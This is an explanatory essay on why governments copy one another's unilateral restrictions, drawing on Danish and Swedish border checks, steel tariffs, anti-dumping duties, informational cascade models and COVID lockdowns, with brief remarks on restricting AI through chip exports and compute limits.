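# When One State Restricts, Do Its Neighbours Follow? Cascades of Unilateral Restrictions, Their Stability, and Controls on AI

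## What counts as a cascade of unilateral restrictions?

A unilateral restriction is a limit that one government imposes without an agreement that binds others to do the same. A cascade is a sequence of such restrictions in which the earlier ones make the later ones more likely. Governments have closed borders, stopped grain exports and shut schools within days of one another, but it is often unclear how much they were responding to each other and how much to the same bad news.

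One small, well-documented case began at midnight on 4 January 2016, when Sweden started requiring train, bus and ferry companies to check the identity papers of passengers arriving from Denmark. At noon Denmark started spot checks on its own border with Germany, initially for ten days. All three countries belong to the Schengen area, a group of European states between which residents can normally travel without showing a passport. Lars Løkke Rasmussen, the Danish prime minister, called the move "a reaction to a decision made in Sweden", according to The Local's *Denmark announces temporary border control* (2016). Denmark lies on the route north, and he worried that if Sweden stopped people without papers, many could be stranded in Copenhagen. More than 91,000 migrants and refugees had entered Denmark from Germany since early September, according to *Statement of Danish Prime Minister Lars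 Løkke Rasmussen at press briefing* (2016), and only about 13,000 had asked for asylum there. Most of the others had probably gone on to Sweden, Norway and Finland. By that evening the German foreign ministry was warning that Schengen was "in danger", DW's *Denmark introduces German border controls* (2016) reported.

Sweden was the first mover in this pair, and Denmark was the follower, meaning a state that restricts partly because another already has. The labels depend on which state one starts with, since Germany had already brought back border checks in September 2015.

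Political scientists study such sequences as policy diffusion. In their introduction to a symposium on the spread of free markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) say diffusion occurs when one government's decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". *On Waves, Clusters, and Diffusion* (2005) proposes using the word only for a process of "uncoordinated interdependence", never for an outcome. By this definition, a treaty that thirty states sign on one day is not a cascade, because the states coordinated. Nor is it a cascade if thirty states adopt the same ban without being influenced by one another's choices.

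### Three kinds of restriction

Entry restrictions, such as passport checks on trains or bans on foreign apps, limit who or what may come in. Export restrictions limit what others may obtain from the restricting state, as when a government forbids its merchants to ship rice abroad after a poor harvest. Self-restraint limits what the state or its own firms may do. For example, a government may stop testing a weapon while its rivals remain free to test theirs.

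Entry restrictions, export restrictions and self-restraint affect other countries differently. An entry restriction can leave other countries with more of whatever the state has turned away, and an export restriction leaves them with less of what it has kept. In both cases, somebody abroad faces a new problem as soon as the rule takes effect, and one obvious response is to pass it on. Self-restraint creates no such problem and may even give a rival an advantage, so one should be cautious about applying lessons from border checks to weapons tests.

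Governments can apply all three kinds of restriction to artificial intelligence. They can ban a foreign chatbot, block exports of AI chips, or cap the size of the models that domestic firms may train.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Training the largest models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which are physical goods that customs officers can stop.

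Model weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Once copies circulate, no government can reliably recall them.

Export controls require a firm to get its government's permission, usually a licence, before it sells listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The government can grant a licence for one buyer and refuse it for another, so a control can be much less restrictive than a ban.

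### Who counts as a neighbour, and how a restriction reaches one

A neighbour here is a state exposed to another's restriction through a shared border, a shared market, rivalry in the same technology or membership of the same federation. Denmark and Sweden are neighbours in the ordinary sense, but two grain exporters on different continents can affect each other just as much if they sell to the same importers. So can two powers racing to build the same weapon or the same sort of AI model. States within a federation, such as California and New York, are exposed to each other because people and firms move freely between them under a common national government.

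Gilardi's survey *Transnational diffusion* (2012) illustrates the market sense with treaties that protect foreign investors. A country that mainly sells coffee to Europe is more likely to sign one if other countries that sell coffee to Europe have signed, but signatures by countries that sell steel to North America make no difference. General openness to trade is a poor guide to which countries will react to which others.

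A restriction can spread from one state to another by six routes.

- Deflection: people, goods or investment that one state turns away head for the next, which restricts in order to keep them out.
- World prices: when some exporters hold back a good, its price abroad rises, and other exporters restrict to keep it cheap at home.
- Information: a government takes another's restriction as a sign that the danger is real or that the measure works.
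- Emulation: a government copies a policy because others have it, without evidence that it worked for them.
- Retaliation: a state restricts in order to punish a state that has restricted it.
- Coercion: the first mover uses its power, for instance over access to its market, to make others restrict too.

Simmons and colleagues used four mechanisms to explain why countries opened up: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. In that setting, competition means cutting taxes and rules to attract capital. Countries that close are trying to keep something out or keep it in, so competition splits into deflection and world prices. Learning corresponds to the information route, and retaliation is not on their list.

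Coercion is an awkward fit among the six. Gilardi would in principle leave it out, because pressure from above differs from states reacting to one another as equals, and he covers it only because much of the literature does. It is still useful to include here, because a state that restricts under pressure does so because another state did, and so counts as a follower. But its behaviour is only weak evidence of what it would have done if left alone.

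### Why matching dates prove nothing

When a shower begins, everyone on a street puts up an umbrella because of the rain, not because others did. Rossman (2009) opens *The Diffusion of the Legitimate and The Diffusion of Legitimacy*, a paper on how practices spread, with this example from the sociologist Max Weber. The rain is a common shock, an event that leads many to act at once without influencing one another. Epidemics, price spikes and refugee movements can be common shocks for governments, and the restrictions that result can have the same pattern of dates as a cascade.

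One might hope to tell the two apart by the shape of the curve. Rossman sets out a standard model for this, first fitted to sales of refrigerators and televisions:

f = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of possible adopters who have already acted, and f is the share who act in the next period. The number p measures the strength of outside forces, and q measures the influence of earlier adopters. If q is zero, everyone responds only to outside forces, and adoption is fastest at the start. With p at 0.3, for example, 30% act in the first period, 21% in the second and about 15% in the third. If q is large and p is small, adoption starts slowly, speeds up as examples accumulate and then levels off, forming an S-shaped curve.

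The simple model holds p constant, but a virus or a flow of refugees builds up over weeks and reaches some countries before others, which alone can produce an S-curve without any influence between governments. The curve can mislead even in more favourable conditions. In a famous study of how doctors took up the antibiotic tetracycline, the original researchers saw contagion between colleagues. Later analysts of the same data, whose work Rossman reviews, mostly concluded that the doctors had adopted the drug too quickly to have influenced each other much. Whether analysts find any contagion depends heavily on how they set up the statistics.

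So a researcher has to do something harder, and show that neighbours' actions predict a state's own action after allowing for its local conditions. Gilardi describes the usual method, which in simplified form amounts to this equation:

policy of state i now = ρ × (weighted average of other states' earlier policies) + β × (conditions in state i) + error

If ρ stays clearly above zero after the model accounts for local conditions, the neighbours seem to matter. The weights determine which link between states the model tests. Giving every bordering state a weight of one and every other state zero tests whether shared borders matter, while weights based on similar exports test whether a shared market does. Unmeasured shocks can still inflate ρ. Researchers commonly address this by giving each year and each country its own baseline, but Gilardi relays a warning that this doesn't fully solve the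 problem.

The first months of COVID-19 are a good test case. Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues found in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (2020) that almost 80% of the countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted the same four measures within two weeks. They accept that a plain count of earlier adopters would have been weak evidence that governments followed each other, since all of them faced a similar problem at about the same time. They therefore counted earlier adopters within each country's own region, such as northern or southern Europe, on the theory that governments look first at those nearby. They followed 36 countries from 15 January to 30 March 2020 and controlled for deaths per head, hospital beds, the share of people over 65, population density and several economic measures.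 Earlier adoption in the region still predicted faster adoption, with each one-unit increase in the measure linked to a rate about a third higher (a hazard ratio of 1.32). A country's own death rate was a rather poor predictor.

That is decent evidence against the plain umbrella story, but weaker evidence against a regional version, because an epidemic also spreads between nearby countries. If ministers feared more than the official figures showed, a neighbouring country's closure would partly be a proxy for the danger there. Sebhatu and colleagues got the same main results when they used confirmed cases instead of deaths, but both counts have known errors.

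For a single pair of countries, documents can show that one state's policy led to the other's, which a regression cannot. Gilardi's survey describes a Venezuelan blacklist of tax havens whose drafters had copied the Mexican law so closely that the text appealed to the Mexican constitution. Mexico's list included Venezuela, so Venezuela blacklisted itself. Danish papers from January 2016 are nearly as direct. Støjberg (2016), the minister for immigration, told parliament in a letter that the decision to introduce border controls arose from the neighbours' measures, above all Sweden's. The timing fits too. Denmark had gone through months of the refugee crisis without border controls, and it introduced them when its asylum applications were falling, from around 5,100 in November to around 2,700 in December.

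Politicians have a motive to blame a foreign government for an unpopular step, and Rasmussen also cited the Europe-wide crisis in the same speech. Most likely, the crisis made controls conceivable and the Swedish checks determined when they began.

We can know that a neighbour mattered without knowing which of the six routes was at work. Simmons and colleagues offer some practical tests. If governments are learning, a policy should spread faster after it has visibly succeeded somewhere. If a powerful state is coercing others, the followers should be those that depend on it most, and researchers should be able to identify the channel of pressure. By the same logic, deflection should show up first in countries on the diverted route, such as Denmark.

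### Persistence and stability

People who call a restriction durable may mean that the follower had good reasons for following. They may instead mean that the restriction is persistent, meaning it stays in force for a long time, or that it is stable, meaning followers would keep it even if the first mover lifted its own or the original reason no longer applied.

How long a restriction lasts is a poor guide to whether the government had good reasons for it. Suppose a government copies a neighbour's ban on a foreign food without looking at the evidence. The ban may last for decades if few voters miss the food and no official ever has to renew it. Another government might stop grain exports after a failed harvest, with good reason, and allow them again four months later when the next crop is in.

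A restriction's stability can even be evidence against the official reason for it. A state that restricted only because another did ought to stop when the other stops. Denmark came close to giving this reason when Støjberg extended its controls to 3 February 2016, citing both the continued high number of arrivals at Europe's southern borders and the Swedish rule for transport companies, which was still in force. If Denmark had reopened its borders the week after Sweden dropped that rule, its stated reasons would have seemed sincere.

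Sweden dropped the rule in May 2017. That same week the EU approved extending border controls in five countries, including Denmark and Sweden, as The Local (2017) reported. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Commission issues opinions on temporary internal border controls in Schengen Area* (2026) covered nine states, again including Denmark and Sweden, whose "temporary" controls had run for more than 12 months. EU law in principle allows such controls for up to two years.

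We cannot tell from the events of 2017 whether the Danish controls were stable, that is, whether Denmark would have kept checking passports if Sweden, the first mover, had really opened up. Sweden gave up only the identity checks by train, bus and ferry companies. It kept its own border controls and said that it would step them up to compensate, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Finally Sweden ends Oresund ID controls* (2017).

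## When does one state's restriction make it costlier for others to stay open?

When Denmark followed Sweden in January 2016, its ministers said the Swedish rule had given Denmark more to lose by leaving its own border open. They did not claim that Sweden had found a better way to run a border. A government in that position may follow a neighbour even if it thinks the neighbour has made a mistake.

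Economists have an exact way of stating this. Let n be the number of other states that already restrict, and let B(n) be what a state gains by restricting when n others do:

B(n) = payoff from restricting − payoff from staying open

Restrictions are strategic complements if B(n) rises as n rises, and strategic substitutes if it falls. A state's choice depends only on the difference between its payoffs from restricting and from staying open. Closures abroad may leave it worse off either way, but that alone gives it no reason to restrict.

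When a restriction deflects goods or people to other states, it tends to give those states more reason to restrict too, which makes the restrictions complements. Suppose a foreign steel industry ships 12 million tonnes a year, 3 million to each of four countries. If one country closes and the mills keep shipping the same total, the other three receive 4 million each. After a second closure the remaining two receive 6 million each, and after a third the last open country receives all 12 million. Real mills would cut production somewhat, so the increases would be smaller, but the pressure on the countries still open would grow with each closure. Asylum seekers who change their route can have a similar effect, and food export bans can add to the pressure by raising world prices.

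Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions can work the other way. When one state cuts, its neighbours suffer less damage without any effort of their own, and they then have less reason to cut. Suppose there are two countries, and one more unit of emissions brings a country an extra benefit of 12 minus its own emissions and causes it extra damage equal to both countries' emissions added together. Each country emits up to the point where the extra benefit equals the extra damage, which is 4 units each and 8 in total. If the first country then cuts to 2 out of concern for the other, the second country's best choice rises to 5. The total falls only to 7, because the second country's increase offsets half of the first country's cut.

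Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, found that a unilateral cut at best lowers total emissions by less than the cut itself, and at worst raises them. Total emissions can rise if the countries later negotiate an agreement, because an early cut changes the terms on which they bargain, but this can't happen in the two-country calculation above.

Later work showed that the result doesn't always hold. In *Free trade and global warming*, Copeland and Taylor (2005) split a country's response to cuts elsewhere into three parts: free riding, carbon leakage and an income effect. Carbon leakage is the move of polluting production to countries with looser limits. The income effect arises because trade changes how rich a country is, and richer countries tend to want a cleaner environment. A country's best reply to foreign cuts may be to cut as well, depending on the size of each part. Brandt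 (2013) reached the opposite result from Hoel by assuming that the first country to cut knows something about the damage that the others don't. If a costly cut is a credible signal that the damage is high, the others cut more.

Whether a restriction is a complement or a substitute therefore depends on what crosses the border as a result, and we cannot tell which it is from the type of restriction alone. The same doubt applies when a state limits its own AI development.

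### A model of ten states

Where restrictions are complements, each state has a threshold, the number of other states that must restrict before it does. The threshold is the smallest n at which B(n) is positive. If B is −3 when no other state restricts, −1 when one does and +1 when two do, the threshold is two.

The idea comes from Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which developed it for riots, strikes and other cases in which people watch one another before acting. His example has 100 people in a square, but ten states are enough to show the process. Suppose their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The state with threshold 0 restricts for its own reasons. The state with threshold 1 then sees one restriction and adds a second, which is enough for the state with threshold 2. This continues until the last state sees nine others restricting and joins them.

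If the second state's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the others stay the same, the first state still restricts, but the cascade stops there because every other state now needs to see at least two restrictions before it follows. The change raises the average threshold from 4.5 to 4.6.

An observer would probably describe the first group as ten anxious governments and the second as nine sensible governments and one eccentric one, though the only difference between the groups is a single step in one government's attitude. Granovetter warns against inferring what a group's members want from what the group ends up doing.

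The general rule fits on one line. If r(t) is the share of states restricting at time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the process stops when F(r) = r. One might suspect that the fragility comes from the neat staircase of thresholds. Granovetter also tried a bell curve, with 100 people and an average threshold of 25. When the thresholds lie close together, about six people at most end up acting. As they spread out nothing much happens until the standard deviation reaches about 12.2, at which point the number who act jumps to nearly 100. A slightly wider mix of opinions, with the same average, turns a minor incident into a general one.

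Governments give some foreign examples more weight than others, and the model can allow for this. If a friend's action counts twice as much as a stranger's, a person with a threshold of 50% may act when only 48 people in 100 have done so, provided enough of them are friends. In Granovetter's simulations, such ties usually disrupted the cascade in which each person's action triggers the next, and the most common result was a single rioter. Real relationships between states would probably also disrupt a cascade that needs every step in the right order.

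The model's main weakness is that nobody can observe a threshold in advance. Assigning thresholds afterwards from the order in which states acted explains nothing, and a government may act late for an unrelated reason, such as a parliamentary recess. Granovetter reports one serious test, in which a doctoral student, David Dozier, used data on family planning in 23 Korean villages. Dozier estimated women's thresholds from their characteristics in 18 villages and predicted adoption in the other five. The threshold model did worse than ordinary methods when the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, and far better when they explained more. Even the good predictions are in some doubt, because some of the characteristics may have resulted from adoption. There are too few comparable border closures for a similar test.

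The model also adds nothing in the case of a pure common shock, where every state would restrict regardless of what the others did, so every threshold is zero.

### What happens when the first mover repeals

In Granovetter's simple version, no one who joins can leave, though he mentions a "reverse bandwagon" in which departures set off more departures. Letting the ten states lift their restrictions shows when a cascade is stable.

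If all ten states restrict and the first mover then repeals, perhaps because an election brings in a government that opposes the policy, the state with threshold 9 sees only eight others restricting and lifts its own restriction. The state with threshold 8 then sees only seven others and does the same. The remaining states follow in descending order of threshold, ending with the state with threshold 1, which lifts its restriction when no others remain.

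Now suppose that repeal is slightly costly, so that each state keeps its restriction even if the number of other states restricting is one below its entry threshold. The first mover repeals as before. The state with threshold 9 now sees eight others restricting, which is just enough for it to stay. The remaining states have at least as much margin, so no other state changes its policy. Nine states go on restricting, although none of them would have started alone and the only state that wanted the policy for its own sake has dropped it.

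A reluctance worth one state made the difference between total collapse and no change, but it gives only limited protection. If the state with threshold 1 also repeals for domestic reasons, the state with threshold 9 sees only seven others still restricting, and the whole group collapses.

A restriction's persistence does not by itself show that followers had good reasons for adopting it. The nine remaining states have learned nothing about the policy since they adopted it. They keep it because the burden of undoing it is slightly greater than the benefit. Small burdens of this kind are common. Firms make investments that depend on a tariff, officials acquire duties they would rather not lose, and a minister who reopens a border takes the blame for whatever comes through it.

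Legal rules can make a restriction easier or harder to end by settling what happens if nobody acts. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, an anti-dumping duty (an extra tariff on goods that a foreign firm sells too cheaply) ends after five years unless a review finds that the dumping and the harm to domestic producers would probably continue or return. Keeping the duty therefore requires a new decision, whereas a restriction with no end date stays in place until it is repealed.

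### Steel after 2018

A tariff is a mild entry restriction because it taxes entry without forbidding it. Steel is a good product for looking for deflection because mills in many countries make similar grades and can redirect shipments from one buyer to another.

The United States imposed a 25% tariff on most imported steel in March 2018. The European Union, which has a single trade policy and so counts as one state here, responded with a safeguard, a temporary limit that WTO rules allow when imports surge. The safeguard was meant to prevent trade diversion, in which steel kept out of the United States is sent to Europe instead, according to *EU's Turn to Managed Trade in Steel* (Gros and Reinhold, 2026). Steel within a quota still entered duty-free, and steel above it faced a 25% tariff. The EU set the quotas close to recent import levels and let them grow.

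This is roughly the design one would expect from a government worried about deflection, because it left existing trade mostly alone and charged for trade above that level.

In June 2025 the United States doubled its steel tariff to 50%. The EU's next step was *Regulation (EU) 2026/1384* (2026), dated 17 June 2026, which replaced its steel safeguard when that expired at the end of the month. The regulation sets an annual quota of 18,345,922 tonnes across 26 product categories, an average cut of 47% from the old safeguard, according to Mondaq's *EU Steel Overcapacity Regulation* (2026). Since 1 July the EU has charged a 50% tariff on steel imports above the quota. EUROMETAL's *EU's new steel regulation published in the official journal* (2026) reports that the EU justified the higher rate by citing differences between tariffs in world markets and the growing risk of trade diversion.

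Deflection explains the higher rate well. With the American tariff at 50% and the European one at 25%, a mill with surplus steel would have had good reason to send it to Europe. But deflection does not easily explain the smaller quota, because a cap near the old level of imports would have been enough to keep out diverted steel, and the EU chose about half that level. Gros and Reinhold, who oppose the new regime, point out that the EU based the quota on the import share of 2013, when imports were at one of their lowest points in decades. An average over several years would have given a larger quota. They regard the choice as political, and American tariffs do not seem to account for it.

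The law's official purpose is also broader than countering diversion. According to HuffPost Greece's *Η ΕΕ θωρακίζει τη χαλυβουργία της* (2026), the European Commission puts global surplus steelmaking capacity at more than 620 million tonnes and expects it may reach 721 million, over five times the EU's annual consumption. Overcapacity on that scale affects importing countries at the same time.

The best evidence for deflection would be the tonnage of steel that went to Europe but would otherwise have gone to America. This is hard to measure because import records don't show where the producer first hoped to sell the steel. The EU's case rests on a risk of diversion, and a government can sincerely believe in such a risk while also finding it a convenient reason to restrict imports.

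Canada and Mexico also raised barriers after the American increase. In June 2025 Canada introduced a 50% surcharge on steel above a quota from countries with which it had no trade agreement. In January 2026 Mexico raised its duties on steel and many other goods from countries with which it had no trade agreement, including China. Both governments had reason to fear diverted steel, but they also had reason to please the United States, which buys most of their countries' exports and from whose tariffs they were seeking relief. Their measures are therefore weaker evidence of deflection than the EU's first safeguard.

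Restrictions on steel create pressure for further ones. More than 70% of British steel exports go to the EU, and the head of Tata Steel UK expected a significant impact from the smaller European quotas combined with Britain's own limits on imports, according to SteelOrbis' *EU steelmakers welcome new quota system* (2026). Restrictions can also deflect trade down the supply chain. If foreign steel costs too much at the border, manufacturers abroad can sell Europe parts and machinery made from it instead. European steelmakers already want the law to cover such goods, and the Commission must examine the idea by 30 June 2027, according to Mondaq.

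The new regime will probably be more stable than the old one. WTO rules required the old safeguard to end by a fixed date. The new law has no end date and requires only an evaluation by 30 June 2029 and every three years after that. EUROFER, the European steelmakers' association, thinks the law could restore up to 15 million tonnes of lost production. The mills that regained production, and their workers, would oppose repeal. Overcapacity would also remain an official reason for the law even if the United States dropped its tariff.

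### Do anti-dumping duties spread?

Researchers cannot distinguish deflection from a common shock with one case, but anti-dumping duties provide hundreds. Each duty applies to a particular product from a particular exporting country, so researchers can see whether a second importer later targets the same product from the same country.

Tabakis and Zanardi (2016), in *Antidumping Echoing*, gathered 5,415 petitions that industries in 47 countries filed between 1980 and 2005, of which 2,790 led to duties or similar measures. They defined an echo as two or more importers having measures in force against the same product from the same exporter, each imposed within five years of the one before. They found 235 such cases, which covered 20.5% of the petitions that led to measures. For example, the United States acted against fresh garlic from China in November 1994, and Canada did so in March 1997.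 Ten importers acted against polyvinyl chloride, a plastic, from the United States. The median gap between successive measures was 16 months, and steel and other metal goods made up 41% of the total.

Among the 15 heaviest users, the chance that a country would act against a given exporter in a given product group in any one year was below 0.025%. If another country had acted against the same exporter and product group in that year or the year before, the chance was 0.721%, about thirty times as high. That chance roughly doubled if more than one other country had done so.

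A common shock could produce those striking ratios. If Chinese farmers start selling garlic very cheaply everywhere, American and Canadian growers will both complain, and each government could respond to its own growers regardless of what the other does.

Tabakis and Zanardi therefore built a model that makes a more specific prediction. Two importing countries buy from the same foreign firm, whose cost of making one more unit rises with its total output. When one importer imposes a duty, the firm sells less there and produces less overall. Its next unit becomes cheaper to make, so it sells more to the other importer. If that cost were constant, a duty in one market would not affect sales in the other. Each government cares about national welfare but gives extra weight to its own industry's profits, and imposing a duty has a fixed cost.

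In their main numerical example, that weight runs from 1, meaning no favouritism, to 6. A government with a weight below 2.66 never imposes a duty. Above 2.78 it imposes one whatever the other does, and above 5.10 it does so at the first opportunity. A government with a weight between 2.66 and 2.78 imposes a duty if the other has and refrains if it has not. These few governments have a threshold of one, and all the rest would act just as they do now if the other importer did not exist.

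That band covers between 2 and 3% of the range. The numbers are illustrative, not estimated from data, so the percentage shouldn't be taken literally. Still, the example shows that deflection can be costly and yet change very few decisions, because most governments either favour their industry enough to act without it or too little to act even with it.

The data fit the prediction that governments follow when their favouritism towards a sector is moderate. Tabakis and Zanardi measured favouritism by the number of anti-dumping measures that a country had imposed in each broad sector from 1999 to 2003. When newer users such as India and China imposed duties, established users such as the United States and the EU became more likely to follow in the sectors that they protected moderately, and less so in the sectors that they protected most. Newer users followed one another in the same way, and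 there is some evidence that they followed established users too. Established users did not follow one another, which does not fit well with a simple deflection explanation. Tabakis and Zanardi suggest that exporters hit by a duty in one established market expect the same treatment in the others and so divert less trade to them.

The measure of favouritism can be criticised because it consists of the behaviour it is meant to explain. The authors accept this but argue that any single duty contributes very little to the measure. Their statistics also allow for anything that affects all trade between two countries in a given year, such as a currency crisis. They do not fully allow for a fall in one exporter's costs for one product, as in the garlic example.

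Earlier research that Tabakis and Zanardi review found that American duties diverted Japanese goods to third countries, which gives some support to the first half of the mechanism. But in their own regressions, fast growth in imports from an exporter never predicted a new duty against it, as it should have if governments were reacting to diverted goods. A large existing market share did predict one. Annual figures with a two-year lag may be too crude to catch a surge, or governments may act before the goods arrive. The second government may also have been responding to information, since Tabakis and Zanardi acknowledge that governments can learn from another country's duty that a particular exporter has been dumping.

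## When do governments copy a restriction because they are unsure what works?

A government that is unsure whether a restriction is worth having can treat another government's choice as evidence. For example, if Canada took the American duty on Chinese garlic as a sign of dumping, it could have followed the United States even if no shipments had been diverted. Governments that copy each other in this way may all end up with the wrong policy, even if each one reasons well.

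*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out a standard model of how uncertainty leads to copying. In an informational cascade, each decision-maker does best to follow those who acted earlier, whatever their own evidence suggests. This is narrower than a cascade of restrictions, which only requires that earlier restrictions make later ones more likely.

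### How careful governments can all be wrong

In the model, governments decide one after another whether to restrict. The restriction is worthwhile either for all of them or for none, and the two possibilities are equally likely at the outset. Each government has private evidence, such as advice from its own scientists, that is right 60% of the time in this example. It can see earlier governments' choices but not their evidence. There is no deflection, so a neighbour's choice matters only as evidence of whether the restriction is worthwhile. A government that finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

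Suppose that the restriction is in truth not worthwhile. The first government has only its own evidence to go on, and there is a 40% chance that this misleads it into restricting. The second government can infer from that choice what the first one's evidence was. If its own evidence also favours the restriction, it restricts. If its own evidence points the other way, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and it tosses a coin. By the same reasoning for the case where the first government stays open, the chances after two governments are:

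- both restrict: 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.28
- both stay open: 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.48
- one restricts and one stays open: 1 − 0.28 − 0.48 = 0.24

A third government that has seen two restrictions will restrict even if its own evidence is against it. The first restriction must have come from favourable evidence, which cancels out the third government's unfavourable evidence. The second may have come from a coin toss, but it is still weak evidence for restricting, because a second government would follow the first 80% of the time if the restriction were worthwhile and 70% of the time if it were not. The third government therefore puts the odds that the restriction is worthwhile at 8 to 7, or about 53%. It would also have restricted with favourable evidence, so the fourth government learns nothing from its choice. The fourth is then in the same position as the third, and so is every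 later government.

If the first two governments disagree, their choices cancel out and the third starts afresh. The chance of ending up in a wrong cascade is therefore

0.28 + (0.24 × 0.28) + (0.24² × 0.28) + … = 0.28 / (1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.37

Most of this risk comes early. The chance that no informational cascade has begun after ten governments is below 0.1%.

A government that ignored everyone else would be wrong 40% of the time. Watching the others has hardly helped, because most of the evidence stays hidden. If 101 governments published their evidence and all went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

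If the first government's evidence is right 61% of the time and everyone else's 60%, the second government copies the first even when its own evidence disagrees, instead of flipping a coin. All the rest copy too, so the whole sequence depends on one government's evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that governments from the third onwards would do better if the first were slightly worse informed than the others, because the second would then follow its own evidence and reveal it through its choice.

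### Why such a cascade should break easily

In an informational cascade, the choices of a hundred governments reveal no more about whether a restriction is worthwhile than the choices of the first two. A newcomer whose own evidence is against the restriction still puts the chance that it is worthwhile at only 53%. If a public report now comes out against the restriction, and such reports are right just 54% of the time, the newcomer's estimate falls slightly below half, even though the report is weaker evidence than any government holds privately. Governments then go back to following their own evidence, at least until a new cascade forms.

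The new cascade may also be wrong, though repeated public evidence makes that less likely. In a version of the model where private evidence is right 75% of the time, the thousandth decision-maker has an 81% chance of being in a correct cascade. That chance rises to 86% with an average of one public release of evidence before then, and to 98% with an average of ten.

When closures elsewhere push goods or people towards the states still open, or when others punish a state that stands out, each new follower can make conformity harder to break. If followers are relying on information alone, the cascade should instead weaken soon after contrary evidence appears, which offers a rough test for real cases.

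Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a possible example of a reversal among 84 growers in a New Mexico village. A new hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old variety, and the share of growers planting it rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the hybrid tasted worse.

### Learning, emulation and avoiding blame

The growers learned from results, by eating the corn, whereas governments in an informational cascade learn only from one another's choices, often before there are any results. A government that uses either kind of evidence is learning, because it is trying to find out whether the policy is a good one.

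Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, distinguish learning from imitation, their usual word for emulation. A government that learns looks at the policy itself, while one that imitates looks at who has adopted it and wants to resemble them. For example, a child who avoids a hot stove after seeing someone get burnt is learning, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitating.

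Fear of blame is a separate motive for copying. A minister who privately doubts a measure may adopt it anyway, because a mistake is easier to defend when a dozen other countries have also made it. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that economists have modelled managers who copy earlier managers to protect their reputation for ability. According to Sebhatu and colleagues, acting along with others in the pandemic could protect a government from looking like "the laggard".

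One can try to tell these motives apart by what followers do. If governments learn from results, they should copy successful repeals as readily as successful policies. If they emulate, they should copy governments they admire or resemble, whatever the results. If they fear blame, they should mainly copy changes that voters regard as safer.

### Antismoking rules in American cities

Shipan and Volden tried to separate several of these routes in one dataset. They followed the 675 American cities with at least 50,000 residents from 1975 to 2000 and recorded when each adopted rules on smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants and young people's access to tobacco.

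They measured learning by the share of the state's population that already lived under a local rule of the same type, and imitation by whether the nearest bigger city in the state had the rule. They also controlled for competition with nearby cities, since a restaurant ban may send smokers to the next town, and for state laws that limited what cities could do. Other controls included income, education and the state's smoking rate.

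When Shipan and Volden included all the routes in one model, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of the population covered raised a city's odds of adopting the rule in a given year by about 38%. A rule in the nearest bigger city raised them by about 58%. Imitation had seemed to triple the chance of adoption when they tested it without the other routes, but much of that apparent imitation was probably learning.

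They then replaced these measures with their values from two years earlier. If smaller cities copy a leader to resemble it, they should do so quickly or lose interest, whereas evidence about a policy stays useful for longer. The coefficient for imitation fell by nearly half, from 0.456 to 0.243, so the boost to the odds fell from about 58% to about 28%. The coefficient for learning fell by less than a quarter, from 3.20 to 2.47. This fits the prediction, but the estimates for imitation are imprecise, and the true effect after two years could be zero or as large as the original estimate.

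The bigger city's example had less influence over time on cities that had not yet acted. Most of the rules stayed in place, and Shipan and Volden note that repeals were rare.

The measure of learning counts how many people live under a rule, which doesn't directly show whether the rule worked. Shipan and Volden defend it on the grounds that later research found antismoking rules effective, and that policymakers may take wide adoption without repeal as a sign of success. But in the model of informational cascades, wide adoption can be weak evidence that a rule works. Cities that copied one another without looking at any results could have produced much the same coefficient.

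Larger cities responded more to the measure of learning and were less inclined to imitate. The estimated effect of imitation disappears in a city of about 1.2 million people. Large cities tend to have more professional governments, which can study a policy for themselves, so this difference is consistent with small cities copying partly because they find a policy hard to judge.

### Lockdowns in 2020 and after

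Governments had much less evidence to guide them in March 2020. Of the five types of measure that Sebhatu and colleagues compared, four were adopted by most OECD countries within two weeks. At least three of those four were restrictions, since the only type that restricted nobody was public information campaigns. The countries differed widely in their hospitals, the age of their populations and how far the virus had spread.

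Countries acted more slowly the more democratic they were. Each extra point on a 100-point scale of electoral democracy was associated with an adoption rate about 6% lower. But the more democratic countries were also more sensitive to what nearby countries had done, which Sebhatu and colleagues had not expected. Perhaps elected leaders needed the example of others to justify such unusual limits on freedom, or perhaps they feared the blame more. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

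However, Ferraresi, Kotsogiannis and colleagues studied more than 132 countries in *The 'Great Lockdown' and its Determinants* and reported that countries on the same pandemic path adopted very different lockdown strategies. This is consistent with the OECD result because rich democracies are a narrower group, and because two countries can both close schools yet differ greatly in overall strictness.

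Sebhatu and colleagues' data stop at the end of March 2020, when few governments had begun to reopen, but they thought that countries would probably follow one another in lifting measures too. Curini, Daniele and Stanig (2025) tested this in *Decision-Making in the Dark*, using daily data on OECD countries from January 2020 to March 2022. They measured how strict each country's rules were with a stringency index, which combines many types of measure into one score. They compared each country's score with its neighbours' scores in the preceding days, taking account of how the epidemic was developing.

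Curini and colleagues found that countries tended to tighten their rules after their neighbours had done so, but found no discernible effect when neighbours relaxed theirs. The pattern was stronger in countries with weaker institutions.

IREF's *Policy emulation and government intervention*, a summary of the research by Curini, reports that a typical increase in neighbours' stringency (one standard deviation) moved a country's own stringency index roughly twice as much as a typical increase in its own deaths per million. This compares only two influences, so it doesn't show how much of a country's lockdown was due to its neighbours.

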